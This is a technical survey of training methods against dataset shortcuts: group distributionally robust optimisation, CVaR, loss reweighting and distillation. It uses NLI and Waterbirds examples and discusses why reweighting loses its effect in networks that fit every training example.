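# Minimax and loss-upweighting training against dataset biases, in single models and in students taught by a teacher

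## Shortcuts in training data, and why average-loss training learns them

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in a training dataset but not in general. Researchers also call it a dataset bias, a spurious correlation or, where paid annotators wrote the data, an annotation artifact. A classifier (a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels) can score very well by relying on a shortcut if its test data come from the same source as its training data, but it fails on inputs where the pattern is missing or reversed. Standard training, which minimises the mean loss over the training set, does little to prevent this. One family of remedies gives more weight to the training examples on which a model does badly. The strictest of these methods minimise the worst loss that a reweighting of the data can produce.

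### Word overlap and water backgrounds

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how a hypothesis sentence relates to a premise sentence. If the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or may be either (neutral). For two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (also written MNLI), crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis per label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that this process left patterns in the hypotheses that help predict the label. Workers often seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, and contradictions by adding a negation. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. A simple text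 classifier that never saw the premise labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

The best-studied shortcut in the field is the overlap pattern, in which a model answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) illustrates it with two premises for the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Both contain every word of the hypothesis, but "The judge was paid by the actor" entails it and "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, so the shortcut gets only the first pair right. In MultiNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples on which the shortcut succeeds and 261 on which it fails. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can fit them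 by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

The problem remains when language models replace the crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI reached 88% on pairs written by GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI itself.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, the standard image example, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so the background predicts the type of bird. A model that relied on this shortcut would classify a mallard on a lake correctly but mistake one in a bamboo forest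 for a landbird.

A minority example is a training example that contradicts a common shortcut. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 photographs.

### What a rare group adds to the mean

Average-loss training, technically empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise

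$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ inputs, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the model, and $\ell$ the loss on one example. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. It is zero for a model that is certain and right, and it grows without limit as that probability goes to zero.

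The same sum can be sorted by group. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and mean loss $L_g(\theta)$, then

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{N}\,L_g(\theta)$$

For waterbirds on land, the factor $n_g/N$ is 1.2%. Suppose a model gives the true label a probability of only 10% on all 56 of these photographs. Each then has a loss of 2.3, and together they add 0.027 to the mean. If relying on the background lowers the loss on the other photographs by 0.03 each, the model that misclassifies the whole group has the lower average loss. The background is a good cue by that standard, since a rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training set.

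Such a rule can also help on new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that a model that minimises average loss faces a trade-off between test loss and dependence on the spurious feature, so some dependence can lower test loss.

The obvious repair is to give each example its own weight $w_i$:

$$J_w(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

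Setting every $w_i$ to $1/N$ gives the plain mean. Multiplying the weights of the 56 photographs by 28 raises their share of the total weight from 1.2% to about 25%. Repeating each of them 28 times in the data has the same effect in expectation.

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) chose the weights of training examples based on the wording of the claims in FEVER, a dataset that pairs claims with evidence supporting or refuting them. In FEVER, 83% of claims containing "did not" are labeled "refutes". Before training, the researchers raised the weights of claims that contain such phrases but have a different label, until the phrases hardly predicted the label. This method requires knowing what kind of shortcut to look for. Methods that upweight high-loss examples try to avoid this requirement by using a model's own losses to set the weights.

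A large network, however, can fit its whole training set. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) on Waterbirds until its training loss was near zero, it classified every training photograph correctly. On test photographs, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% for the worst group. When all training losses are near zero, giving some of them more weight changes the training objective very little.

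The failure here comes from how the network fits the rare examples. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analyse a linear model and attribute the failure to a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. A model that uses the background only has to memorise the exceptions. In their experiments, upweighting the minority failed in this regime, while removing part of the majority worked. The trade-off in the arithmetic above becomes clear when the network can't fit every example. With a strong penalty on large parameters, average-loss training on Waterbirds reached 97.6% accuracy on the whole training set and 35.7% on its worst group.

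### High loss as a sign, and its other causes

These methods all assume that minority examples keep a high loss for longer than the rest during training. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, observed this on handwritten digits coloured so that colour matched digit in 99% of the training images. Their classifier named the digit correctly in 50.3% of test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for one trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour instead, the same correlation did no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%. They argue that a shortcut hurts only when it is easier to learn than the real cue.

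The loss curves fit that account. In the harmful case, the loss on images that agreed with the shortcut dropped quickly to zero. The loss on images that contradicted the shortcut rose at first and started to fall only after the loss on the agreeing images was almost zero. In the harmless case, the two curves were nearly the same.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found the same lag in text in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, which introduced the term "minority examples". They trained BERT, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, on MultiNLI and tracked the minority examples, which were non-entailment pairs with at least 80% word overlap. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs (passes through the data) to approach zero, much longer than the average loss. On held-out data, overall accuracy stopped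 improving around epoch 5, while accuracy on the minority pairs stopped improving around epoch 10.

The model learns the exceptions mostly from these few examples. Tu and colleagues deleted non-entailment pairs from the training set, starting with those with the highest overlap. After they deleted 6.4%, most pretrained models did little better than chance on a test of the overlap shortcut. Deleting the same number of random examples did not cause this drop.

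Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, cite this lag as the reason for putting more weight on high-loss examples. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, rely on a closely related effect when they upweight the examples that a first, briefly trained model gets wrong. High loss picks out minority examples much more cleanly in some datasets than in others. An example can also have high loss for at least two reasons other than being a minority example.

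Some examples are hard to learn even when they aren't scarce. The PAWS dataset (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains sentence pairs with high word overlap, some of them paraphrases and some not, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Tu and colleagues trained models directly on 11,990 of these pairs, and separately on as many pairs from HANS, McCoy and colleagues' test of the overlap shortcut. Every model soon reached 100% on HANS, but the models struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with all the data, even though training on PAWS itself meant that counterexamples were no longer scarce. The PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average against 9.2) and grammatically more complex. Tu and colleagues conclude that patterns like these need more examples, which upweighting the existing ones can't supply.

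The other cause is a wrong label. Nam and colleagues point to earlier work in which networks learned correctly labelled examples first and randomly labelled ones late. Networks likewise learn shortcut-following examples before minority ones. A gull over the sea mislabelled "landbird" and a gull in a forest correctly labelled "waterbird" both contradict the background rule, so both will have a high loss under it. Upweighting the forest gull helps, but doing the same for the mislabelled gull trains the model towards an error.

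### Accuracy measures and test sets

Three measures recur in the experiments. Typical accuracy is accuracy on test data drawn like the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data drawn differently, which includes sets built so that a known shortcut fails. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst:

$$\min_{g}\ \Pr\big(f_\theta(x)=y \mid (x,y)\in g\big)$$

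The first and last of these need some care on Waterbirds, whose test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. To report typical accuracy, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues therefore average the group accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the training set.

FEVER-Symmetric is the most elaborately constructed of the test sets. For a claim such as "Tim Roth is an English actor", with evidence that supports it, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second pair in which he is American in both the claim and the evidence. Matching each claim with the other pair's evidence gives two more pairs, with the opposite label. Every claim then occurs once as supported and once as refuted, so a model that ignores the evidence scores 50%. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on these.

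| Test set | What it measures |
|---|---|
| HANS | Accuracy on 30,000 template-made NLI pairs with complete word overlap, half of them not entailments (McCoy and colleagues) |
| FEVER-Symmetric | Whether a fact-checking model uses the evidence or only the claim (Schuster and colleagues) |
| PAWS | Telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases when both have high word overlap (Zhang and colleagues) |
| SNLI-hard | Accuracy on the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong (Gururangan and colleagues) |
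| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy over bird type and background (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues) |
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy for hair colour (blond or not) in celebrity photographs, over hair colour and gender; blond men are 1,387 of 162,770 training images (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues) |
| MultiNLI with negation groups | Worst-group accuracy over the three NLI labels and the presence of a negation word in the hypothesis; entailments with negation are 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues) |
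| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy for detecting toxic online comments, over 16 overlapping groups defined by toxicity and the demographic identity mentioned (Liu and colleagues) |

Baseline scores on these datasets vary considerably between papers. Liu and colleagues got 72.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from average-loss training after choosing the training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, 12.6 points above what Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues got. Tu and colleagues raised BERT's score on HANS from 53.8% in earlier work to 62.5%, mainly by training for longer. A method's gain is therefore most informative when the same experimenters also ran the baseline.

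Gururangan and colleagues themselves point out that the "hard" examples in SNLI-hard are not necessarily free of artifacts. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves that word mostly in entailed and neutral pairs, which creates a new shortcut.

### Knowledge distillation

Several methods of the family involve two models, a trained teacher and a student that learns from it. In ordinary knowledge distillation the student learns to match the teacher's predicted probabilities, often alongside the true labels. If $p_i$ are the student's probabilities for example $i$ and $q_i$ the teacher's, a common form of the loss is

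$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell(p_i,y_i)+\lambda\,D(p_i,q_i)\Big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The teacher's probabilities are "soft": where the label is just "entailment", the teacher might give 70% to entailment, 25% to neutral and 5% to contradiction, and so pass on that the case was a close one. Stacey and Rei (2023), in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, use the two parts in sequence, first the labels and then the squared difference between the probabilities.

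Students are usually trained because large models are impractical in many applications, and a small model generally does better with a teacher's help than with labels alone. But the distillation loss is also a mean over the training set, so a rare group has as little weight in it as in ordinary training, and a teacher that relies on a shortcut gives the student probabilities that reflect that shortcut. In Stacey and Rei's experiments, distillation from BERT raised the accuracy of TinyBERT, a student with 4.4 million parameters, from 78.3% to 80.3% on the SNLI test set and from 57.0% to 60.0% on SNLI-hard, the hard part of that test set. The student's drop from the full test set to the hard part hardly changed, from 21.3 points to 20.3, while the teacher's drop was 10.3.

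## Minimising the worst-case loss over groups or over the hardest fraction

The weighted loss $J_w$ leaves the weights open, and someone who doesn't know the shortcut has no obvious way to choose them. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) sets them by a worst case instead. The practitioner names a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might face, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the parameters with the lowest worst expected loss over that set:

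$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

When every $Q$ is a distribution over the training examples, each $Q$ is a list of nonnegative weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, and the expected loss under $Q$ is $J_w(\theta)$. The inner maximum finds the allowed weights that give the current model its highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to reduce that loss. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the equal weights $1/N$, this is average-loss training.

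If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every possible list of weights, the maximum puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss, which may well be mislabelled. A common choice is every distribution within some distance of the training distribution, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that such broad sets can produce overly pessimistic models, optimised for distributions that are implausible in practice. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the set by capping the weight of each example, while group DRO lets only the shares of whole labelled groups vary.

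### The hardest fraction of examples

CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the mean loss of the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. Writing $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\max_{w}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\ell_i \;:\; 0\le w_i\le \tfrac{1}{\alpha N},\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i=1\Big\}$$

The weighted sum is largest when the $\alpha N$ hardest examples get the maximum weight and the others get zero. At $\alpha=1$ CVaR is the mean loss, and at $\alpha=1/N$ it is the highest single loss.

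An equivalent form is easier to train with:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_{\beta}\Big\{\beta+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\ \ell_i-\beta)\Big\}$$

Here $\beta$ is a loss threshold, and examples with loss below it contribute nothing to the gradient for $\theta$. The expression is a sum over examples, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent can lower it by updating $\theta$ and $\beta$ together. The set of hard examples changes as the model learns, whereas Liu and colleagues fix it once in Just Train Twice.

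CVaR bounds the loss on groups without needing group labels. If a group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, its mean loss can't exceed $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, because one of the allowed weightings spreads the weight evenly over that group. But covering a rare group requires a very small $\alpha$. For the waterbirds on land, $\alpha$ must be 1.2% or less, so at any moment only the 56 hardest of the 4,795 photographs would affect training. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, similarly object that treating the high-loss examples as the worst group, as this kind of method does, discards much of the training data and lowers overall accuracy.

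### The worst labelled group

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, though not at test time. Its uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the groups. With $q_g$ as the weight of group $g$, and $L_g(\theta)$ again as its mean loss, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\;\max_g\;L_g(\theta)$$

where the $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average of group losses is highest when all the weight sits on the group with the highest loss. The factor $n_g/N$, which gave the waterbirds on land only 1.2% of the ordinary objective, has gone.

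Lokhande and colleagues cover the intermediate case, in which only some examples have group labels. They also maximise the loss over the possible group memberships of the unlabelled examples, while keeping the groups' overall shares close to known or estimated proportions. If the true memberships satisfy that constraint, the resulting worst-case loss is an upper bound on the group DRO loss computed with full labels.

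### Ninety ones and ten zeros

To see how the objectives differ, suppose the model is a single number $c$, fitted by squared loss to 90 targets of 1 and 10 targets of 0. Each target of 1 has loss $(1-c)^2$, and each target of 0 has loss $c^2$.

The average loss is $0.9(1-c)^2+0.1c^2$, which is lowest at $c=0.9$, the mean of the targets. Group DRO minimises the larger of $(1-c)^2$ and $c^2$. The two are equal at $c=0.5$, and moving $c$ in either direction raises one of them, so the minimum is at $c=0.5$.

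For CVaR with $\alpha=0.5$, only the 50 highest losses count. When $c$ is above 0.5, the zeros have higher losses than the ones, so those 50 are the ten zeros and any 40 of the ones. Their mean loss is $0.2c^2+0.8(1-c)^2$, which has a minimum of 0.16 at $c=0.8$. When $c$ is below 0.5, all 50 are ones and their mean loss is above 0.25, so $c=0.8$ minimises CVaR.

| Objective | Fitted $c$ | Loss on the ones | Loss on the zeros | Mean loss over all 100 |
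|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Group DRO | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

As $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.2, the CVaR answer moves from one end of this table to the other, following $1-0.1/\alpha$, and below 0.2 it stays at 0.5. CVaR can therefore match group DRO in this problem without knowing which targets belong together, because the rare group is also the one with the high loss. Fully protecting the zeros raises the mean loss from 0.09 to 0.25, and if those ten zeros were recording errors, that increase would bring no benefit.

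### The group DRO algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would mean computing the loss on the whole dataset before each update. Sagawa and colleagues instead adjust the group weights gradually, alongside the model:

1. Start with some set of group weights, for instance equal ones.
2. Pick a group at random, each with the same probability, and draw one training example from it.
3. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
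4. Divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the model on the same example, scaling the gradient by the group's weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$. Then return to step 2.

In practice they use small batches and momentum. The update is easier to analyse with the mean loss of each group in place of the loss on one example, which is how Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write it:

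$$q_g^{(t)}\;\propto\;q_g^{(t-1)}\exp\!\big(\nu\,L_g(\theta^{(t-1)})\big)$$

with $\nu$ as the step size. If the weights start out equal, repeated multiplication makes each one proportional to $\exp\big(\nu\sum_{s<t}L_g(\theta^{(s)})\big)$. The weights therefore depend on each group's total loss so far, and a group that was hard for a long time keeps a high weight for a while after the model has learned it.

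If training on the 90-and-10 problem starts from $c=0.9$, with weights of 0.5 each and $\nu=1$, the ones have loss 0.01 and their weight grows by a factor of 1.01. The zeros have loss 0.81 and their weight grows by a factor of 2.25. Dividing by the sum gives weights of 0.31 for the ones and 0.69 for the zeros. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the weighted loss moves $c$ to about 0.78. The zeros still have the higher loss, so their weight keeps rising and $c$ keeps falling. If $c$ drops below 0.5, the ones become the harder group and their weight starts to rise. The only resting point is $c=0.5$ with equal weights.

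An earlier version of group DRO put the weight on the group with the highest average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that, if the loss is convex in the parameters, averaging the parameters over $T$ steps of their own version gives a worst-group loss within a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the lowest achievable. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the support for using the method on them is experimental. Its running time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%, because computing losses and gradients takes up most of the time.

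### When the worst case is also a reweighted average

The group DRO answer to the 90-and-10 problem also minimises the average loss on a reweighted version of the data. If the ones and the zeros each get half the total weight, each 0 counts nine times as much as each 1. The weighted average loss is then $0.5(1-c)^2+0.5c^2$, which is smallest at $c=0.5$.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist when the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters, and the set of allowed parameters and the uncertainty set are both convex and compact. The DRO solution then also minimises the expected loss under a single distribution $Q^*$ in $\mathcal{Q}$. The proof uses the fact that swapping the minimum and the maximum doesn't change the result under these conditions.

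This doesn't make DRO redundant, since finding $Q^*$ generally means solving the DRO problem. Equal group weights are right for the 90-and-10 problem only because the two groups are equally easy to fit. If the ten zeros are replaced with five targets of $-1$ and five of 1, their mean is still 0, but no single number fits them well, and their mean loss is $c^2+1$. Equal weights still give $c=0.5$, with losses of 0.25 on the ninety ones and 1.25 on the other ten. Group DRO now puts all the weight on the harder group and gives $c=0$, where both losses are 1. Compared with equal weights, this reduces the harder group's loss by a fifth but quadruples the loss on the ninety ones.

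Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, describe the same problem with data from bad cameras. One group's loss stays high whatever the model does, so plain DRO trains for that group alone and can raise the other groups' losses to match. They suggest subtracting a constant from each group's loss before taking the maximum. If the constant is the lowest loss the model could reach on that group alone (0 and 1 here), the answer returns to 0.5.

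For non-convex losses the equivalence is weaker. Słowik and Bottou prove that a local minimum of the DRO objective is a stationary point of some weighted average, but a stationary point only has zero gradient and could be a maximum. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average gives one of 1.0. The DRO solution is a compromise between the two points that is poor under every weighted average, so no choice of weights leads to it.

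How much this matters for real networks is less clear. Słowik and Bottou cite evidence that the loss surface along a large network's training path is nearly flat in most directions and curves strongly upward in a few, so cases like the counterexample should be rare. They add that the usual algorithms, which alternate between updating the loss weights and updating the model, wouldn't find such a solution anyway. They see no substantial practical difference between running such an algorithm and minimising the average loss on a well-chosen mixture.

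A comparison by Sagawa and colleagues suggests that choosing the mixture well is the hard part. They tested group DRO against a fixed scheme that samples every group equally often, tuning regularisation strength and stopping time for both. Equal sampling came fairly close on the image data, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of average-loss training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling seemed to overemphasise the rare group there at the expense of the others. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because on the image data group DRO had an extra setting that favours small groups.

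### Networks that fit every training example

Group DRO has the same problem as any other reweighting once a large network has brought every training loss close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues used it with standard settings to train ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI. Both group DRO and average-loss training reached at least 99% accuracy on every group of the training data. On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO was hardly better than average-loss training on the worst group of the test data.

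They then used two methods to stop the networks from fitting the data perfectly. They raised the penalty on the squared size of the parameters (an $\ell_2$ penalty) to 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. They also used early stopping, training the image networks for one epoch instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and training BERT for three epochs instead of 20.

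| Dataset and setting | Worst group, average loss | Worst group, group DRO | All test data, average loss | All test data, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
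| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Regularisation helps group DRO but mostly hurts the worst group under average-loss training, which lowers accuracy on the rare group when the network can't fit every example. Comparing the two methods at the same regularisation settings therefore overstates group DRO's advantage, particularly in the rise from 6.7% to 86.0%. With each method at its own best settings, group DRO still raises worst-group accuracy substantially, from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI.

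In Sagawa and colleagues' own results, group DRO gains 17 points on Waterbirds in the standard setting, although they summarise that setting as one where it brings no improvement. The strong penalty didn't help BERT, where every strength they tried gave worst-group accuracy similar to or worse than no penalty. Only early stopping helped.

Even a regularised network generalises less well on small groups than on large ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term $k/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $k$ is a tuned constant and $n_g$ is the group's size, so that training gives small groups more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA, worst-group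 accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

All these results depend on knowing the groups, but the labels needn't be perfect. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, for 64 groups in total. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct grouping and 37.8% for average-loss training. Tuning is a bigger concern, because they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which on Waterbirds had the same even split of backgrounds as the test set. They expect tuning on an ordinary, skewed validation set to be harder and noisier.

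### Why the weights stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already seen fixed weights lose their effect. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images it classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs this effect had disappeared for most of the weight ratios. With a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images. Individual runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%.

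The form of the cross-entropy loss explains much of this. Let $s$ be the margin of an example with two possible labels: the model's score for it, signed so that a positive value means a correct answer. For large margins the loss is close to $e^{-s}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-s}=e^{-(s-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 thus has the same effect as taking 5.5 off the margin. Once a network separates the training data, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its parameters, so the margins grow without limit and a difference of 5.5 stops mattering. For linear models, the decision boundary converges to the one as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. This maximum-margin boundary depends only on where the examples are, so repeating an example 28 times doesn't move it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*,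 formalised the effect and extended the analysis to weights that are themselves optimised during training.

Zhai and colleagues prove a more general result for generalised reweighting, their term for any method that minimises a weighted loss, even if the weights change at every step. Their simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds a combination of the input vectors to the parameters, and the weights affect only which combination is added. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one total combination, added to the starting parameters, fits all the training targets. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at the same solution as average-loss training. The 90-and-10 problem is different because one number can't fit both targets, so the weights determine the compromise.

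They extend this to very wide neural networks and also study regularisation. Under an $\ell_2$ penalty, if the training loss still falls below some small $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised average-loss training by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The weights can therefore have much effect only if the penalty is strong enough to keep the training loss well above zero. This agrees with the results on CelebA and Waterbirds. The strongly penalised Waterbirds network still classified 97.5% of its worst training group correctly, but a network can classify most examples correctly and still have a substantial loss on them if the penalty keeps its predictions from becoming too confident.

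These theorems cover CVaR less fully than group DRO. The regression result applies to CVaR if every training loss goes to zero. The classification results assume that every example keeps some positive weight, but CVaR gives most examples zero weight.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give the main reply in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* They blame the exponential shape of the loss rather than the size of the model. They replace $e^{-s}$ at large margins with a loss that falls more slowly, such as $1/s$. A weight of 256 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, which matters however large the margins become. For a theoretical setting with one common and one rare class, they prove that the maximum-margin classifier makes at least 12.5% errors on balanced test data. With their loss, the error goes to zero as the sample grows if the weight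 on the rare class is about the cube of the imbalance ratio. In experiments on CelebA and an imbalanced image dataset, their reweighted loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Zhai and colleagues accept this result and show that it also holds for changing weights that settle over time.

The theorems of Zhai and colleagues don't rule out that reweighting helps in practice, because they apply to extremely wide networks trained for a very long time. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of extreme weights on BERT took more than 100 epochs to settle, while people usually fine-tune it for three or four. Zhai and colleagues concede that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but they cite benchmark studies in which reweighting methods, even with early stopping, did little better than average-loss training in real applications.

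Removing examples avoids the difficulty, since it changes which points the model has to fit. Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling a class changed their networks' predictions where weighting the loss had not. An $\ell_2$ penalty restored part of the effect of the weights, but dropout (randomly switching off units during training) did not. As they point out, the effective size of a weight then depends on the strength of an otherwise unrelated penalty.

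### Group DRO in 2026

Recent work applies group DRO to fine-tuned language models and tries to make it less sensitive to its settings. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters to label messages between patients and clinicians with communication codes and to extract the words that support each label. The groups are nine communication codes, and the two most common account for more than 65% of the labels. The method therefore targets rare and difficult kinds of label, and the study doesn't directly test shortcuts.

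Fodeh and colleagues criticise the standard algorithm for several reasons. Its exponential update never brings a weight to zero, so easy groups keep some of the adversarial weight. Small batches often miss rare groups, which makes the updates noisy. Because the weights must sum to 1, raising one group's weight lowers the others. Fodeh and colleagues also call the update stateless with respect to long-term difficulty, which seems inconsistent with weights that accumulate every past loss. STaR-DRO tracks a moving average of each group's loss, uses a different update that can set weights to exactly zero, and converts the result into multipliers that can raise a group's loss, up to a limit, but never lower it.

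On the three smaller Llama models, standard group DRO lowered the F1 score for codes (which combines precision and recall, out of 100) by an average of 1.91 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. STaR-DRO improved the average label F1 by 1.08 points over ordinary fine-tuning and by 2.20 over standard group DRO. It also reduced the average validation loss per group by 21.3% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The F1 gain is modest and comes from a single collection of messages, with 448 for training. The failure of standard group DRO may be the more useful finding for anyone who plans to apply it unchanged to a language model.

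Shen, Lin and Wang work on how much robustness to ask for. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026), they start from a version of group DRO that penalises group weights for moving away from equality:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_q\;\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{G} q_g L_g(\theta)-\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big(q_g-\frac1G\Big)^2\Big\}$$

where $G$ is the number of groups (they also include an ordinary penalty on the parameters). With $\eta=0$ this is plain group DRO, and a very large $\eta$ gives every group the same weight. In the example with ninety ones and five targets each of $-1$ and 1, group DRO put all the weight on the harder ten and gave $c=0$, while equal weights gave 0.5. Setting $\eta=1$ puts three quarters of the weight on the harder group and gives $c=0.25$.

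The usual way to choose $\eta$ is to train one model for each candidate value and compare their worst-group losses on validation data. Shen and colleagues instead learn $\eta$ during training. An inner problem fits the last layer of the network to the training data by group DRO for a given $\eta$, and an outer problem adjusts $\eta$ and the rest of the network to lower the worst-group loss on the validation data. They prove that this generalises about as well as an exhaustive search over values while needing less computation, and report better worst-group results when the test data also shift within groups. Most of the network is therefore trained directly on the validation data, which an ordinary search uses only to compare models. The validation data must have group labels, but in one variant most of the training data need not, because a second model, also trained by the outer problem,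 estimates the probability that each unlabelled example belongs to each group.

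## Just Train Twice: upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong

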